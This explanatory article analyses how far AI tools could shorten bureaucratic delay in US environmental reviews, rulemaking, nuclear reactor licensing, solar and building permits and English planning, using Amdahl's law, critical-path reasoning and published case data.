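# Will AI in Government and Legal Services Erase Bureaucratic Delay?

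## What is bureaucratic delay made of, and why would it slow a fast AI?

Bureaucratic delay is the time people, firms and public bodies spend waiting for an office or a court to make a decision. A builder waits for a permit, a utility for permission to run a power line across federal land, a company for a licence, a litigant for a judgment. These waits range from weeks to years. Government agencies, law firms and people without lawyers have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to search, draft and check documents, and some developers of these tools promise shorter waits.

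In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future system that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, with millions of copies at work. He does not expect it to transform the world in days because it would be limited by, among other things, the speed of the outside world, including communication with people, and human constraints such as legal requirements on clinical trials and the behaviour of governments. Such an AI could write a complete permit application in minutes and then wait months for the permit, as a human applicant does.

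Writers disagree about how much these limits constrain AI. Amodei thinks they loosen with time, because a capable AI could, for instance, help improve the clinical trial system or create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. A reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), gives more weight to institutional and legal constraints than he does. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, count regulation among several "speed limits" between a new AI capability and its economic effect, along with the need to build products and change how organisations work. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on AI's power should lie outside the AI systems, so they welcome some friction.

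Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption, which narrows the argument a good deal. Permits and licences hold back only those who apply for them. Amodei's argument has the same limit, because he assumes an AI that does not want to break the law.

For people who do apply, the argument from delay holds only while institutions stay slow. If agencies and courts use the same technology as applicants, both applicants and institutions may take less time. Whether they do depends on what the delay consists of.

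### Where the days go

Officials who study administrative processes have long separated waiting from work. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Lean Government Metrics Guide* (2014), which adapts methods that manufacturers use to cut waste, distinguishes "lead time", the total time from submission to result as the customer experiences it, from "processing time", the time someone spends working on the case. In the guide's hypothetical example, a process with 30 days of lead time has 1.5 days of processing, or 5%.

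A two-way split groups the other 95% together, although it includes waits with different causes. It is more useful to divide the elapsed time, meaning the calendar time from application or filing to a final, usable decision, into five parts. The table does this for an invented example in which a workshop waits 100 days for a small permit from a state agency to discharge treated water.

| Part of the elapsed time | What it covers | In the invented permit | Days |
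|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | Someone is reading, drafting, checking or deciding | Staff review the file and write the permit | 6 |
| Queueing time | The case waits because the people or systems that handle it are busy | The file sits behind other files | 29 |
| Exchange time | Questions and answers travel between applicant, agency and other bodies | The agency asks for a missing drawing and consults a wildlife office | 20 |
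| Fixed wait | A period that the law sets must pass, whatever the workload | The public has 30 days to comment | 30 |
| Challenge time | Opponents can appeal or sue, and any appeal or lawsuit runs its course | The appeal window closes with no appeal | 15 |

If the agency buys software that does the six days of reading and drafting in an hour, and nothing else changes, the workshop still waits 94 days. If the software also clears the queue and ensures that every application arrives complete, with the wildlife office's answer attached, the wait falls to 45 days, all of them set by law.

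The parts affect one another, so the table alone does not show how much faster drafting would shorten the delay. EPA's guide estimates an office's staffing needs by multiplying the hours per application by the applications per year and dividing by 2,080, the hours an employee works in a year. In its example, 300 applications at 14 hours each require about two employees. If a tool cuts the 14 hours to seven, the same two employees can handle 600 applications, and a backlog will shrink so long as new applications do not rise to fill the capacity. Cutting working time can therefore also cut queueing time, and by many more days than the work itself took.

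But cases also stall for reasons unrelated to how much work they require. E-Enterprise for the Environment's *A Framework of Sample Metrics* (2018), a guide to measuring permitting written by EPA, state and tribal staff, includes a count of applications on hold because staff do not know what to do with them, have not asked for guidance, or are waiting for a manager to decide. In one of its sample cases, an office has 300 permits past a 60-day legal deadline because staff write new wording for each permit. A library of tested terms and a standard template address this, and an AI drafting tool plausibly would too. In another case, a permit passes through 19 steps and four levels of sign-off and can take ten months. The remedy there is a written delegation of authority that removes three rounds of review for most applications, which a drafting tool would not do.

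Exchange time grows with every round of correction. EPA's guide gives another illustrative example, in which 30% of documents pass the first step without correction, 60% the next and 90% the last, so only 16% get through the whole process without rework. Some exchange time is spent waiting for the applicant, who may take weeks to find a missing document, and some waiting for other public bodies. E-Enterprise for the Environment suggests counting the applications that run late because an agency did not consult other governments early enough, or consulted them one at a time instead of all at once.

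In real cases the parts overlap. Staff can draft conditions while the comment period runs, for example, and then the five figures add up to more than the elapsed time. The sensible rule is to assign each day to whatever the case could not proceed without on that day. The problem doesn't arise with the invented permit, because everything happens in sequence.

### What reviews, comment periods and courts require

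Most of the American evidence on AI and delay comes from a few procedures. The simplest is an ordinary agency review, in which officials compare an application with the legal standards and then approve it, refuse it or attach conditions.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions before taking them. This includes permitting private projects that need federal approval. The agency must publish its findings, but it can still approve a project with bad effects. There are three levels of review.

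A categorical exclusion is the lightest form of NEPA review. The agency decides in advance that a class of actions does not normally have significant effects, and later actions in that class go ahead with minimal documentation. The Congressional Research Service describes these as typically minor actions that an agency repeats often, and notes that an exclusion does not exempt them from NEPA. Most NEPA reviews do not take the longest form.

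If no exclusion applies, and the agency either foresees no significant environmental effect or does not know whether there will be one, federal law (the U.S. Code) requires it to write an environmental assessment of at most 75 pages, not counting citations and appendices. The assessment ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a conclusion that the agency must write an environmental impact statement (EIS). An EIS is required for any action with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect, and is limited to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity. An agency can sometimes rely on an existing assessment or EIS instead of writing a new one. *The NEPA Process* (2026), a flowchart from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, includes a step for checking whether this is possible.

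The steps of an EIS show how the five kinds of time arise in practice. According to EPA's *National Environmental Policy Act Review Process*, last updated in April 2025, the agency first publishes a notice of intent and decides with the public which issues and alternatives to study. It then publishes a draft, takes comments for at least 45 days, considers them, does more analysis if necessary, and publishes a final EIS with its responses. After at least 30 more days, it can issue a record of decision explaining what it chose and why. The two minimums add up to 75 days of fixed wait. Neither appears in the sections of the U.S. Code that set NEPA's deadlines. For certain large projects, however, the U.S. Code (2021) set a comment period of 45 to 60 days, with exceptions. An agency can shorten a wait set by its own procedures, but only Congress can change one set by statute.

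Since 2023 the law has also limited the time for the whole document to two years for an EIS and one year for an assessment. The clock starts when the agency decides it needs the study, tells the applicant that a right-of-way application is complete, or issues its notice of intent, whichever comes first. It stops when the agency completes the document. The deadline does not cover the applicant's earlier preparation or any later lawsuit, so an agency can meet it on a project that takes much longer overall. The agency can also extend the deadline after consulting the applicant, and the applicant can ask a court to order a new schedule, normally of no more than 90 days. CEQ's timelines for 1,276 actual impact statements also follow the official milestones.

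Some of the exchange time in NEPA comes before any analysis. When several agencies have a part in a project, one must lead. If they cannot agree on which one within 45 days of a written request, the affected parties can ask CEQ to choose, and CEQ has 40 days to do so, so the choice can take up to 85 days. But the statute lets applicants draft the assessment or EIS under the agency's supervision, and an applicant with a fast AI could do that very quickly. The agency must still evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents.

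Agencies make most rules that have the force of law through a procedure called notice and comment. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, traces the procedure's minimum requirements to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. It must consider the relevant material people submit before making the rule final and, as the General Services Administration explains, address that material in the final notice. ACUS's *Rulemaking* notes that the act also allows exceptions.

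The APA sets no length for the comment period. According to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, Executive Order 12866 on regulatory review recommends at least 60 days. The White House's regulatory office, which reviews rules under the same order, generally takes up to 90 days and can extend its review once, by 30 days. An agency whose AI drafts a rule in an afternoon would still face these periods, though most of them rest on presidential instructions that a president could change.

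People who object to an agency's decision can take it to court for judicial review. *Introduction to Federal Rulemaking and Public Participation* (Taufa and Gleason, 2022) explains that a court can block a rule when the agency has not followed the required procedure and has not given a satisfactory explanation with a rational basis. The possibility of a lawsuit affects the work before anyone files one. In E-Enterprise for the Environment's case of the 300 late permits, staff fill their library with wording from earlier permits that nobody had challenged in court. Commenters also have reasons to write with a lawsuit in mind. For certain large projects, the U.S. Code allows a NEPA lawsuit only from a party that commented during the review. Somebody must also have raised the issue in enough detail to alert the agency, unless the agency gave no reasonable chance to do so.

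A lawsuit between private parties divides in the same way. The judge reads and writes, the case waits behind others, the lawyers exchange filings, the rules give each side a set time to answer, and the loser may appeal.

### What "erase" could mean

People who say that AI will erase bureaucratic delay may mean one of three things. The most modest claim is that the time officials and lawyers spend drafting and checking nearly vanishes. The second is that the total wait falls several-fold, so that a permit that took 100 days takes 20 or 30. The boldest is that delay no longer holds back anyone who can act fast.

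Evidence for the claim about tasks is often presented as if it supported the other two. One example is *PermitAI*, a project of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which is part of the US Department of Energy. The laboratory is building AI services that search old environmental reviews, sort public comments, help experts draft documents with source citations, and screen projects for possible categorical exclusions. It describes these as ways to speed up individual tasks and says that they "support, not replace" expert review. It also presents the project as "Faster federal permitting using AI" and credits it with reducing delays. The project may reduce delays, since quicker comment sorting lets experts start earlier, but showing this would require the dates of application and final decision in comparable cases with and without the tools, including cases that went to court.

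A measured drop in elapsed time would not by itself show that AI caused it. An agency can greatly shorten the wait for a type of project, without any software, by moving such projects from an environmental impact statement (EIS) to a categorical exclusion. If the agency adopts AI in the same year, it may be tempted to credit the AI.

Shorter waits alone would not establish the claim about constraint, because how much a delay constrains someone depends on how fast they could otherwise move. In the invented permit example, 45 days remained after the software had done all it could. For the workshop's owner, that is much better than 100 days. An AI would also have to wait those 45 days before it could lawfully discharge the water, and in that time it could do 450 days' worth of human thinking at ten times human speed, or more than twelve years' worth at a hundred times.

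## How much can automation shorten a process when some steps cannot be hurried?

When software cut the invented permit's six days of reading and drafting to an hour, the workshop still waited about 94 days instead of 100. Computer scientists describe this effect with Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. Likewise, the permit steps that cannot be hurried limit how much automation can shorten the wait.

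### The ceiling

Let T stand for the elapsed time of a process, and suppose a tool makes a share p of it go s times faster. The rest still takes (1 − p) × T, and the share that the tool handles now takes p × T/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up for the whole process, and T cancels out:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the tool were infinitely fast, p/s would be zero and the speed-up would reach its ceiling of 1/(1 − p). A tool that handles steps taking up half the elapsed time can at most halve the total.

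| Share of elapsed time the tool handles | Speed-up if the tool is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI can speed up only half of a process, measured by elapsed time, replacing a tool that works 10 times faster with one that works 100 times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0. The faster tool makes a large difference only when AI can handle almost every step. Anyone who promises a five-fold cut in a wait is also claiming, perhaps unknowingly, that AI can handle at least 80% of the elapsed time.

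The share p must include every day the tool eliminates, including days when nobody was working on the file. In the hypothetical permit, the software that also cleared the queue and the exchanges removed 55 of the 100 days, making the process about 2.2 times as fast.

### Steps that set the finishing date

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. In practice an agency runs several at once, so the finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Suppose a wildlife consultation takes 90 days while staff spend 60 days drafting. An AI that drafts in an hour saves no time, because the consultation still ends on day 90. If the wildlife office instead cuts the consultation to 30 days and drafting still takes 60, the process gets only 30 days shorter, because drafting now finishes last. Only days on the critical path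 count towards p, and shortening a step can change which steps are on that path.

Running steps in parallel can shorten a process without AI and without speeding up any single step. An agency that consults three outside bodies one after another, at 40 days each, waits 120 days. If it writes to all three on the same day, it waits 40. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* explains that other agencies with legal authority over a project can join work on its environmental impact statement as cooperating agencies, which lets the lead agency coordinate their analyses with its own.

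Agencies can also shorten an applicant's wait by doing some of the work early. A programmatic review covers a whole programme or a group of related projects, and "tiered" reviews of single projects then build on it. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, an analysis of federal review documents for the non-profit Clean Air Task Force, found that a tiered EIS for a low-carbon energy project took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for a standard one. The samples are small and the ranges overlap a good deal. The 593 days also exclude the programmatic review, which took a median of 914 days when it was an EIS, but an applicant who arrives after that review is finished does not have to wait for it.

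Sometimes the environmental review isn't what holds up a project. Beale Air Force Base in California missed its one-year deadline for an environmental assessment of two entry gates after staff found unmapped wetlands and half the natural resources team left. In the list of missed deadlines that the Council on Environmental Quality sent to Congress in June 2025, the Air Force says the delay had no effect on its mission because the project had no funding. Researchers at the think tank Resources for the Future found that 11 of 24 solar projects and 6 of 14 wind projects needed more than four years after their review to complete construction, according to *RFF study on permitting and litigation of solar and wind*, a post on a climate campaign's forum. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay, though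 that view is contested.

### What instant drafting would do for an impact statement

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) has the best official figures on how long an environmental impact statement (EIS) takes, covering 1,903 final statements. The median time from the notice of intent to the final EIS was 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years for those finished in 2019. The share that took two years or less rose from 24% to about 41%. The council prefers the median to the average because a few reviews take far longer than the rest, including 15 that took between 13 and 14 years.

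There is little later data. The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Publications and Reports* still listed no newer edition in August 2026. An independent *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) adds federal records for 2025 and 2026, but some lack the starting date needed to calculate a duration. Zapatka and Landau, whose data runs into 2025, report a median of 33 months for low-carbon energy projects and 21 months for solar. These medians are not evidence that reviews have slowed since 2024, because they measure time to the agency's decision rather than to the final EIS, and they pool reviews from about 2010 onwards.

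None of these figures show how the 26 months divide. Zapatka and Landau write that poor data has kept anyone from working out which parts of the process cause the delay, and CEQ did not subtract the periods when work on an EIS had stopped. Caltrans, California's transport department, publishes a rough split for its own road projects since 2007. The median time from the notice of intent was 38.6 months to the draft EIS and 69.9 months to the final one, so a little over half of the time came before the draft, when an agency is doing studies and writing. But California's road projects are much slower than the national median, and the months before a draft include a lot of waiting.

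Any estimate of what AI could save here rests on assumptions. Take the 26 months as a single chain of steps. The 45-day minimum comment period takes 1.5 of them, and no tool can shorten that. The other 24.5 months consist of drafting, meaning all the reading, analysis and writing that an AI could do by itself, and of everything else, such as field surveys, consultations, queues and sign-offs. If drafting then takes no time at all:

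| Drafting as a share of the 24.5 months | Months left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 19.9 | 1.3 |
| Half | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| Three quarters | 7.6 | 3.4 |

Even in the most favourable row, the process runs less than five times faster. Surveys, consultations and queues account for most of that limit. If only the fixed 45-day wait remained, the process would run 17 times faster.

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) list of missed deadlines gives some idea of which row is realistic. CEQ asked 14 departments and 40 independent agencies to explain every review that had overrun between June 2023 and June 2025. Nearly all the answers concern environmental assessments, and the list excludes reviews that finished on time. Still, a few answers separate time spent working from time spent waiting. The Department of Housing and Urban Development took just over twelve months to review an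 apartment project called Magnolia Landing. Eight of those months passed between the department's invitation to submit a final application and the applicant's submission, and active review took no more than five. Four other apartment projects on the list had active reviews of no more than five to seven months. Active review includes more than drafting, so these cases fit the two upper rows better than the bottom one.

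But while the department waited, the developer may have spent some of the eight months preparing documents. An AI on the developer's side could have shortened that time, and an estimate that covers only the agency's work would miss this.

Late in a review, there may be no drafting left to speed up. For a new building at Fort Meade, the National Security Agency's home in Maryland, officials had three of the four signatures they needed by December 2024. The last stalled in the base's legal office from January, and the review finished in May. Delays at this stage were also common nationally. After a final EIS, an agency had to wait at least 30 days before issuing its decision, but the median wait was 2.8 months. CEQ takes this as a sign that something other than its rules was delaying decisions.

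The official timeline also starts late. In E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, Alex Herrgott, a former federal permitting official, describes months of studies that companies have to complete before an agency will accept an application and announce the EIS. He thinks those studies should happen during the public review, which would let them run in parallel with other steps. For an applicant, the process therefore takes longer than CEQ's 26 months, and AI could help with the paperwork that makes up part of the extra time.

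### A model of reactor licensing

The most detailed attempt to calculate what would remain of a process after automation concerns nuclear reactors. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the applicant's AI and the regulator's AI should question each other directly. The team works at the US government's Argonne and Idaho National Laboratories.

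When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) need more from an applicant, they issue a "request for additional information". A manager reviews the question, it passes through a central office, and the applicant prepares a formal answer. The cycle typically takes 60 to 90 days. The company NuScale had to answer more than 4,000 such questions when it applied to have its small reactor design certified. It spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour on the application, according to figures that Dave and colleagues cite. Some of that went on work other than correspondence, because NuScale redesigned valves in its emergency cooling system during the review and the NRC had to go over the affected parts again.

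Dave and colleagues call their proposal the Regulatory Context Protocol. Each of the two organisations keeps its own documents and agents private, but every message between them goes into a shared, signed record that neither can alter undetected. The agents can settle simple factual questions between themselves, but a named official must cryptographically sign any binding act, such as a formal request.

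To design the protocol, the team had a language model sort 1,236 documents from the NRC's files on advanced reactors. Responses to formal requests made up 69% of them, and 95% of the documents showed no "blocking issue", such as an applicant waiting for guidance from the NRC. The team then ran a pilot, a mock review of software that monitors a sodium test loop at Argonne. It built the agents for both the regulator and the applicant, and the NRC made no decisions. The regulator's agent asked for the software's alarm settings and then for its detection times, and the applicant's agent answered both questions in under two minutes. When the regulator's agent asked about software testing, it became clear after two rounds that the formal test reports were not finished, so it drafted a formal request for a human reviewer to approve. The pilot stops there because answering the request would take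 engineering work by people.

Dave and colleagues used a model to estimate how much AI could shorten a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reactor review. They put a fully manual review, which they call a reconstructed baseline, at 42 months and $89 million. If the applicant and the NRC each use AI agents internally but still exchange formal documents, the estimate falls to 21 months and $54–73 million. With agent-to-agent review, it falls to 15 months and $21–44 million. Fifteen months would be within the 18-month limit that a 2025 executive order set for reactor reviews.

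The $89 million is the cost of 4,000 requests at an average of 89 hours each and $250 an hour. It covers only the questions and answers, so it is less than a fifth of what NuScale spent. The savings depend on how much labour AI displaces, which the team estimated itself. In its most cautious case for agent-to-agent review, AI displaces 53% of the labour on complex questions. That is much more than the gain in one of the experiments the team cites in support, where consultants with AI worked 25% faster.

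Dave and colleagues estimate the time with a critical-path calculation. They divide the 4,000 questions into routine, standard, complex and novel ones. Within each class, most questions are independent and go through as one batch, while the others form chains in which each question depends on the previous answer. The total is the time for the slowest class plus six months of work before the application.

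In their numbers the 291 novel questions take longest. With agent-to-agent review, the batch of 252 independent ones needs 15 days of physics simulation, 84 days for specialists to check the drafts at three a day, and five days to pass between the organisations, or 104 days in all. The other 39 form chains up to six questions deep. Each link takes 15 days of simulation, seven of human review and five of exchange, and six links make 162 days. Adding up the days by type shows what fills the 15 months:

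| Days on the critical path | Each side uses its own AI | Agent-to-agent review |
|---|---|---|
| Work before the application | 180 | 180 |
| Human review | 126 | 126 |
| Physics simulation | 105 | 105 |
| Exchange between the organisations | 210 | 35 |
| Total | 621 (about 21 months) | 446 (about 15 months) |

The table omits drafting because it never adds to the total time. An agent needs about six hours to draft an answer to a novel question, and it does this while the 15-day simulation is running. The estimate is therefore 15 months in both the cautious and the optimistic scenarios, and in this model a better AI would make the review cheaper but no faster.

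The chains also show that the 95% figure is a poor guide to how long a review takes. Thirty-nine questions, about 1% of the total, account for 162 of the 266 days after the application goes in. Even if nearly every document moves freely, a review can still be slow when a few questions have to be answered one after another.

The complex questions limit further savings. By the same formulas, they take about 245 days, only three weeks less than the novel ones, mostly because specialists have more than 2,000 drafts to check. If simulation were instant, the novel questions would take about 163 days, 103 fewer than now, but the complex ones would still take 215, so the review would end only 51 days sooner.

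### Is the remaining delay really exchange time?

Dave and colleagues argue that the gap between their two AI scenarios is "structural, not algorithmic", and that only a shared standard for agents can close it. In their time estimate, the gap comes entirely from the assumption that each exchange of novel questions takes 30 days through formal documents and five days through the protocol. Over seven exchanges, that 25-day difference adds up to about six months. They give sources for the reviewers' capacity and the share of independent questions, but not for these two durations. If organisations with good AI tools could complete a formal exchange in 15 days, the protocol would save a little over two months.

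The five days also look optimistic. The pilot answered simple questions in two minutes, but the finish date depends on novel questions, which need specialists and signatures. The pilot passed hard questions to people. The model includes time for simulations and for reviewing drafts, but none for engineers to redesign a valve.

In the middle scenario, the remaining cost is $64 million with separate AI tools and $28 million with agent-to-agent review, a gap of $36 million. Dave and colleagues assume that separate tools automate less of each organisation's internal work, because an agent without structured data from the other side can do fewer tasks. If both approaches had the same automation rates, the $64 million would fall to about $43 million. So roughly $21 million of the gap depends on that assumption, and about $15 million on the paperwork between the organisations.

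The 42-month baseline is weaker still, because Dave and colleagues state it without applying their own formulas to a manual review. Readers therefore can't tell which steps produce the first 21 months of savings. If their numbers are right, AI inside each organisation would save those 21 months and better exchange would save the other six of the 27 they expect. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a set of slides from May, compares the same 15 months and $28 million with NuScale's seven years and $500 million. This makes the saving look much larger, but the $28 million still covers only questions and answers.

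Records of real reviews support a milder version of the claim. In 2007 Caltrans began making environmental decisions on highway projects that a federal agency had previously made, which removed one organisation from the chain. The median time from the start of studies to the finding that ends an environmental assessment fell by about 27%, from 54.1 months to 39.7. For a full environmental impact statement it fell from 193.9 months to 69.9, but the earlier figure is based on only five cases. Caltrans is reporting on its own programme, and other things changed over those years too. A fall of about a quarter is still plausible, though the process took more than three years even after the change.

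The explanations in CEQ's list also suggest that exchange causes some of the delay. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in rivers and wetlands, repeatedly blames endangered species consultations, state water-quality certificates and slow applicants. It also often cites its own staff's workload, as does the Forest Service. Some of what looks like exchange time is really time spent in another office's queue. The environmental assessment for a runway at Harvey Field, an airport in Washington State, ran late waiting for the National Marine Fisheries Service, which had built up a backlog after the person handling such cases retired. An agent could have delivered the question to the service in seconds, but the question would then have joined the same backlog unless the service was willing to let an AI answer it without a specialist.

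## Can routine approvals be made instant?

The question about Harvey Field's runway had to wait for a specialist, but many applications don't need one. A family's application for rooftop solar panels is like many the local building office has already approved, and the decision depends on facts such as the size of the system and the type of equipment. If software can check those facts against the building code, the application doesn't have to wait in a queue.

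### What makes a case routine

Software can approve an application without human review only if the rules require no judgement. A program can check whether a shed stands two metres from the boundary, but it can't settle in the same way whether an extension suits the character of a street, because competent planners may disagree about that. The facts must also be available as data, such as a distance typed into a field, because a line on a scanned drawing is much harder to use. Approval can't be instant if anyone else has a right to be heard first. A neighbour entitled to object, for example, needs time to read the application, and software can't shorten that time.

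*AI could be the tool*, an opinion essay in The Journal on Irish planning, contrasts cities that plan by strict numerical rules with Ireland, where officials have wide discretion. The essay argues that AI could do much of the checking quickly, but only after councils replace the vague wording in their plans with precise wording, which it describes as the hard part. After that change, fairly simple software could do much of the checking, but planners will lose some of the discretion they now use to turn down bad designs.

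### From application to permit without an official

The best-measured example is SolarAPP+, an online portal that issues permits for solar panels and batteries on homes. The US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed it with local governments and the solar industry, and launched it in July 2021. Cook, Akar and colleagues (2024), in *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)*, describe how it works. Most automated approvals would follow similar steps:

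1. Intake. The contractor enters the specifications of the system online.
2. Completeness check. An online form can refuse to continue while a required field is empty, so nobody has to write to the applicant weeks later about a missing document.
3. Rule check. The software compares the entries with requirements from national building, electrical and fire codes.
4. Issue. If the system complies, the contractor gets approval at once. Some local authorities let SolarAPP+ collect the fee and issue the permit, while others issue it through permit software they already had.
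5. Audit. After the installation, an inspector visits with a checklist and an electrical diagram that SolarAPP+ generated from the application.

The audit makes it safer to skip the earlier review. No official reviews the design before approval, so the inspector is the first to see whether the roof matches the form. SolarAPP+ can also only approve applications by itself, and a system outside its eligibility rules can still go through the local authority's ordinary review. Automated decisions against people are riskier, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed when it wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients.

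### How much time instant solar permits save

Cook and colleagues compared SolarAPP+ projects with projects that went through ordinary review in the same places in 2023. They asked 47 local authorities for records and got usable data from 32, though not all of those 32 could supply dates for the whole process. The figures are medians in business days.

| | Ordinary review | SolarAPP+ |
|---|---|---|
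| Permit review, panels only | 7 | 0 |
| Permit review, panels and battery | 9 | 0 |
| Application to passed inspection, panels only | 47.5 | 33 |
| Application to passed inspection, panels and battery | 52 | 29 |

For panels alone, the review became instant and the whole process became about 1.4 times as fast, or about 1.8 times as fast with a battery. Most of the remaining 33 days are spent on steps other than review, since the contractor still has to install the panels and someone has to be home for the inspector.

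Local authorities told the laboratory that a manual review takes 25 to 60 minutes of staff time, so a typical file that took seven business days spent almost all of that time in a queue. Around 13% of ordinary permits took more than 30 business days, compared with fewer than 1% of SolarAPP+ permits.

The whole process got 14.5 days shorter, but the review that the software replaced took a median of only seven days, so the software may not account for the whole gain. Two things could explain the difference. Medians of separate stages don't add up exactly, and the seven days cover a single submission, without the extra rounds when an office asks for changes. But Cook and colleagues did not control for differences between the two groups, and they warn that installers who choose SolarAPP+ may be quicker anyway. If the software saved only seven days, it made the process about 1.2 times as fast.

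The laboratory's other evaluations found similar savings. NREL's *SolarAPP+ Pilot Analysis*, which covers five local authorities and 16 contractors in 2020 and 2021, found that projects finished 12 days sooner on average. NLR's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026), published under the laboratory's new name, also found a saving of 12 business days, based on medians. In 2024 the portal handled 37,393 permits, and 73% of them included a battery, up from 26% in 2023. The laboratory that built the tool produced all of these evaluations. An outside evaluation that matched similar installers would be more convincing.

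The time saved also depends on how slow the office was before. Among the pilot communities, Pleasant Hill had little time to save because its median review already took less than a day, compared with 24 days in Tucson, according to Solar Industry's *NREL-Led Solar Permitting Platform Lessens Project Times by Nearly Two Weeks*.

Skipping human review does not seem to have made installations much worse. Across 11 local authorities, 35% of SolarAPP+ projects without batteries failed at least one inspection, compared with 29% of the others. Without Phoenix, the rates were 23% and 26%. Most failures came from poor workmanship, which a paperwork review wouldn't have caught. Still, a failed inspection means another visit, and the 33 days include those visits.

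These studies also stop timing before the customer can use the panels, because the electricity company must first approve the connection to the grid. pv magazine's *NREL study finds US solar interconnection delays a common problem* (2015) reports that small systems in 16 states took an average of 63 business days from the application to the electricity company until permission to operate. The company's review of the application took 27 of those days and construction took four. These figures are more than ten years old, but they show how a homeowner with an instant permit can still have to wait for a different organisation.

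None of this needed AI in the current sense, because the software compares typed entries with fixed requirements. Adoption was slow, even though the tool is free and issues permits in seconds. For the 97 local authorities that had adopted it by the end of 2023, the median time from first contact to pilot was 505 days. The most common reasons offices gave for delaying were trouble connecting it to their existing software, trouble with payments, and conflicts with local codes. More than 70 of the 97 adopted it in the last months of 2023, when it had already been available for two years, largely because California had begun to require automatic permitting.

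### AI plan checks for buildings

Plans for a house are harder to check than a solar form because most of the information is in drawings. AI might help by reading the drawings and turning them into facts that a program can test.

Los Angeles became a prominent test site after the Eaton and Palisades fires of January 2025. California gave the city and county free use of eCheck, Archistar's AI tool for comparing building plans with local rules. *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool*, a release from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), promises faster permits. LA County (2025) opened its pilot to people rebuilding single-family homes in two communities and described the tool as a check against zoning rules. *City Launches Beta Testing*, from the Los Angeles Mayor's Office, describes the city's version as a voluntary check that owners run before they apply and go through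 the usual plan check.

Archistar told early users that results could take up to ten business days while it refined eCheck. That is longer than the seven days a typical solar permit spent in ordinary review. Gordon (2025), in an article on the company's website, writes that a local team reviews every plan. As of January 2026, eCheck could not yet examine structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, according to the slides for LA County's *Rebuilding Together Workshop* (2026). An owner whose plans passed the check would still need an engineer to confirm that the house was structurally sound.

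The city says it aims to improve the plans that owners submit and so streamline permitting. This is a sensible use, because fixing a mistake before filing avoids a round of corrections later. The state, the city, the county and the vendor all promise faster permitting, but they don't base this on a comparison with similar owners who skipped the check. LA County also offered other shortcuts, including pre-approved plans and easier approval for people who rebuild much the same house. So if rebuilding permits came through faster, it would be hard to tell how much eCheck contributed.

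Other American cities are buying tools for the same purpose. Robbie Sequeira's Stateline article *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* describes several. Honolulu's CivCheck compares applications with local codes and guides applicants through corrections. Louisville is testing a tool with a small group of builders, and a spokesman for the mayor says it could cut "avoidable" resubmissions by half or more. Denver is paying about $4.6 million over five years for a tool that it hopes will raise the share of applications accepted in the first round from about 37% to 80%.

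Denver's target would matter a good deal if the city met it. If every round had the same chance of success, an application would need 2.7 rounds on average at a 37% success rate and 1.25 at 80%. Applicants probably do better on their second try than on their first, so the actual saving would be smaller. But each avoided round also saves the applicant another wait in the queue, and the tool could reduce the number of rounds without making any decisions. Still, the 80% is a goal. Flor Alvidrez, the only council member who voted against the contract, relayed doubts from local architects and developers that AI could handle complicated zoning codes and the peculiarities of individual sites.

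### England's planning tools

England's planners have more discretion than American officials checking solar permits, but the government is trying to speed up their most common cases, such as house extensions and loft conversions. Its main tool is PlanAssist, which Google DeepMind and the British company Faculty developed with the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). According to OKDIARIO's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, a Spanish news report, PlanAssist checks that the documents and drawings are complete, looks for constraints such as protected trees, compares the proposal with local and national policy, and searches for neighbours' objections. It then drafts a report with references, which an officer can edit before deciding.

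Larter and Thacker (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report that the tool cuts the time officers spend assessing these applications by up to 58%. This figure comes from the tool's developer and is based on trials in three councils that volunteered. It also measures working time, while the government aims to cut the average elapsed time from eight weeks to four. An officer who spends a few hours on an eight-week case would directly save only an hour or two.

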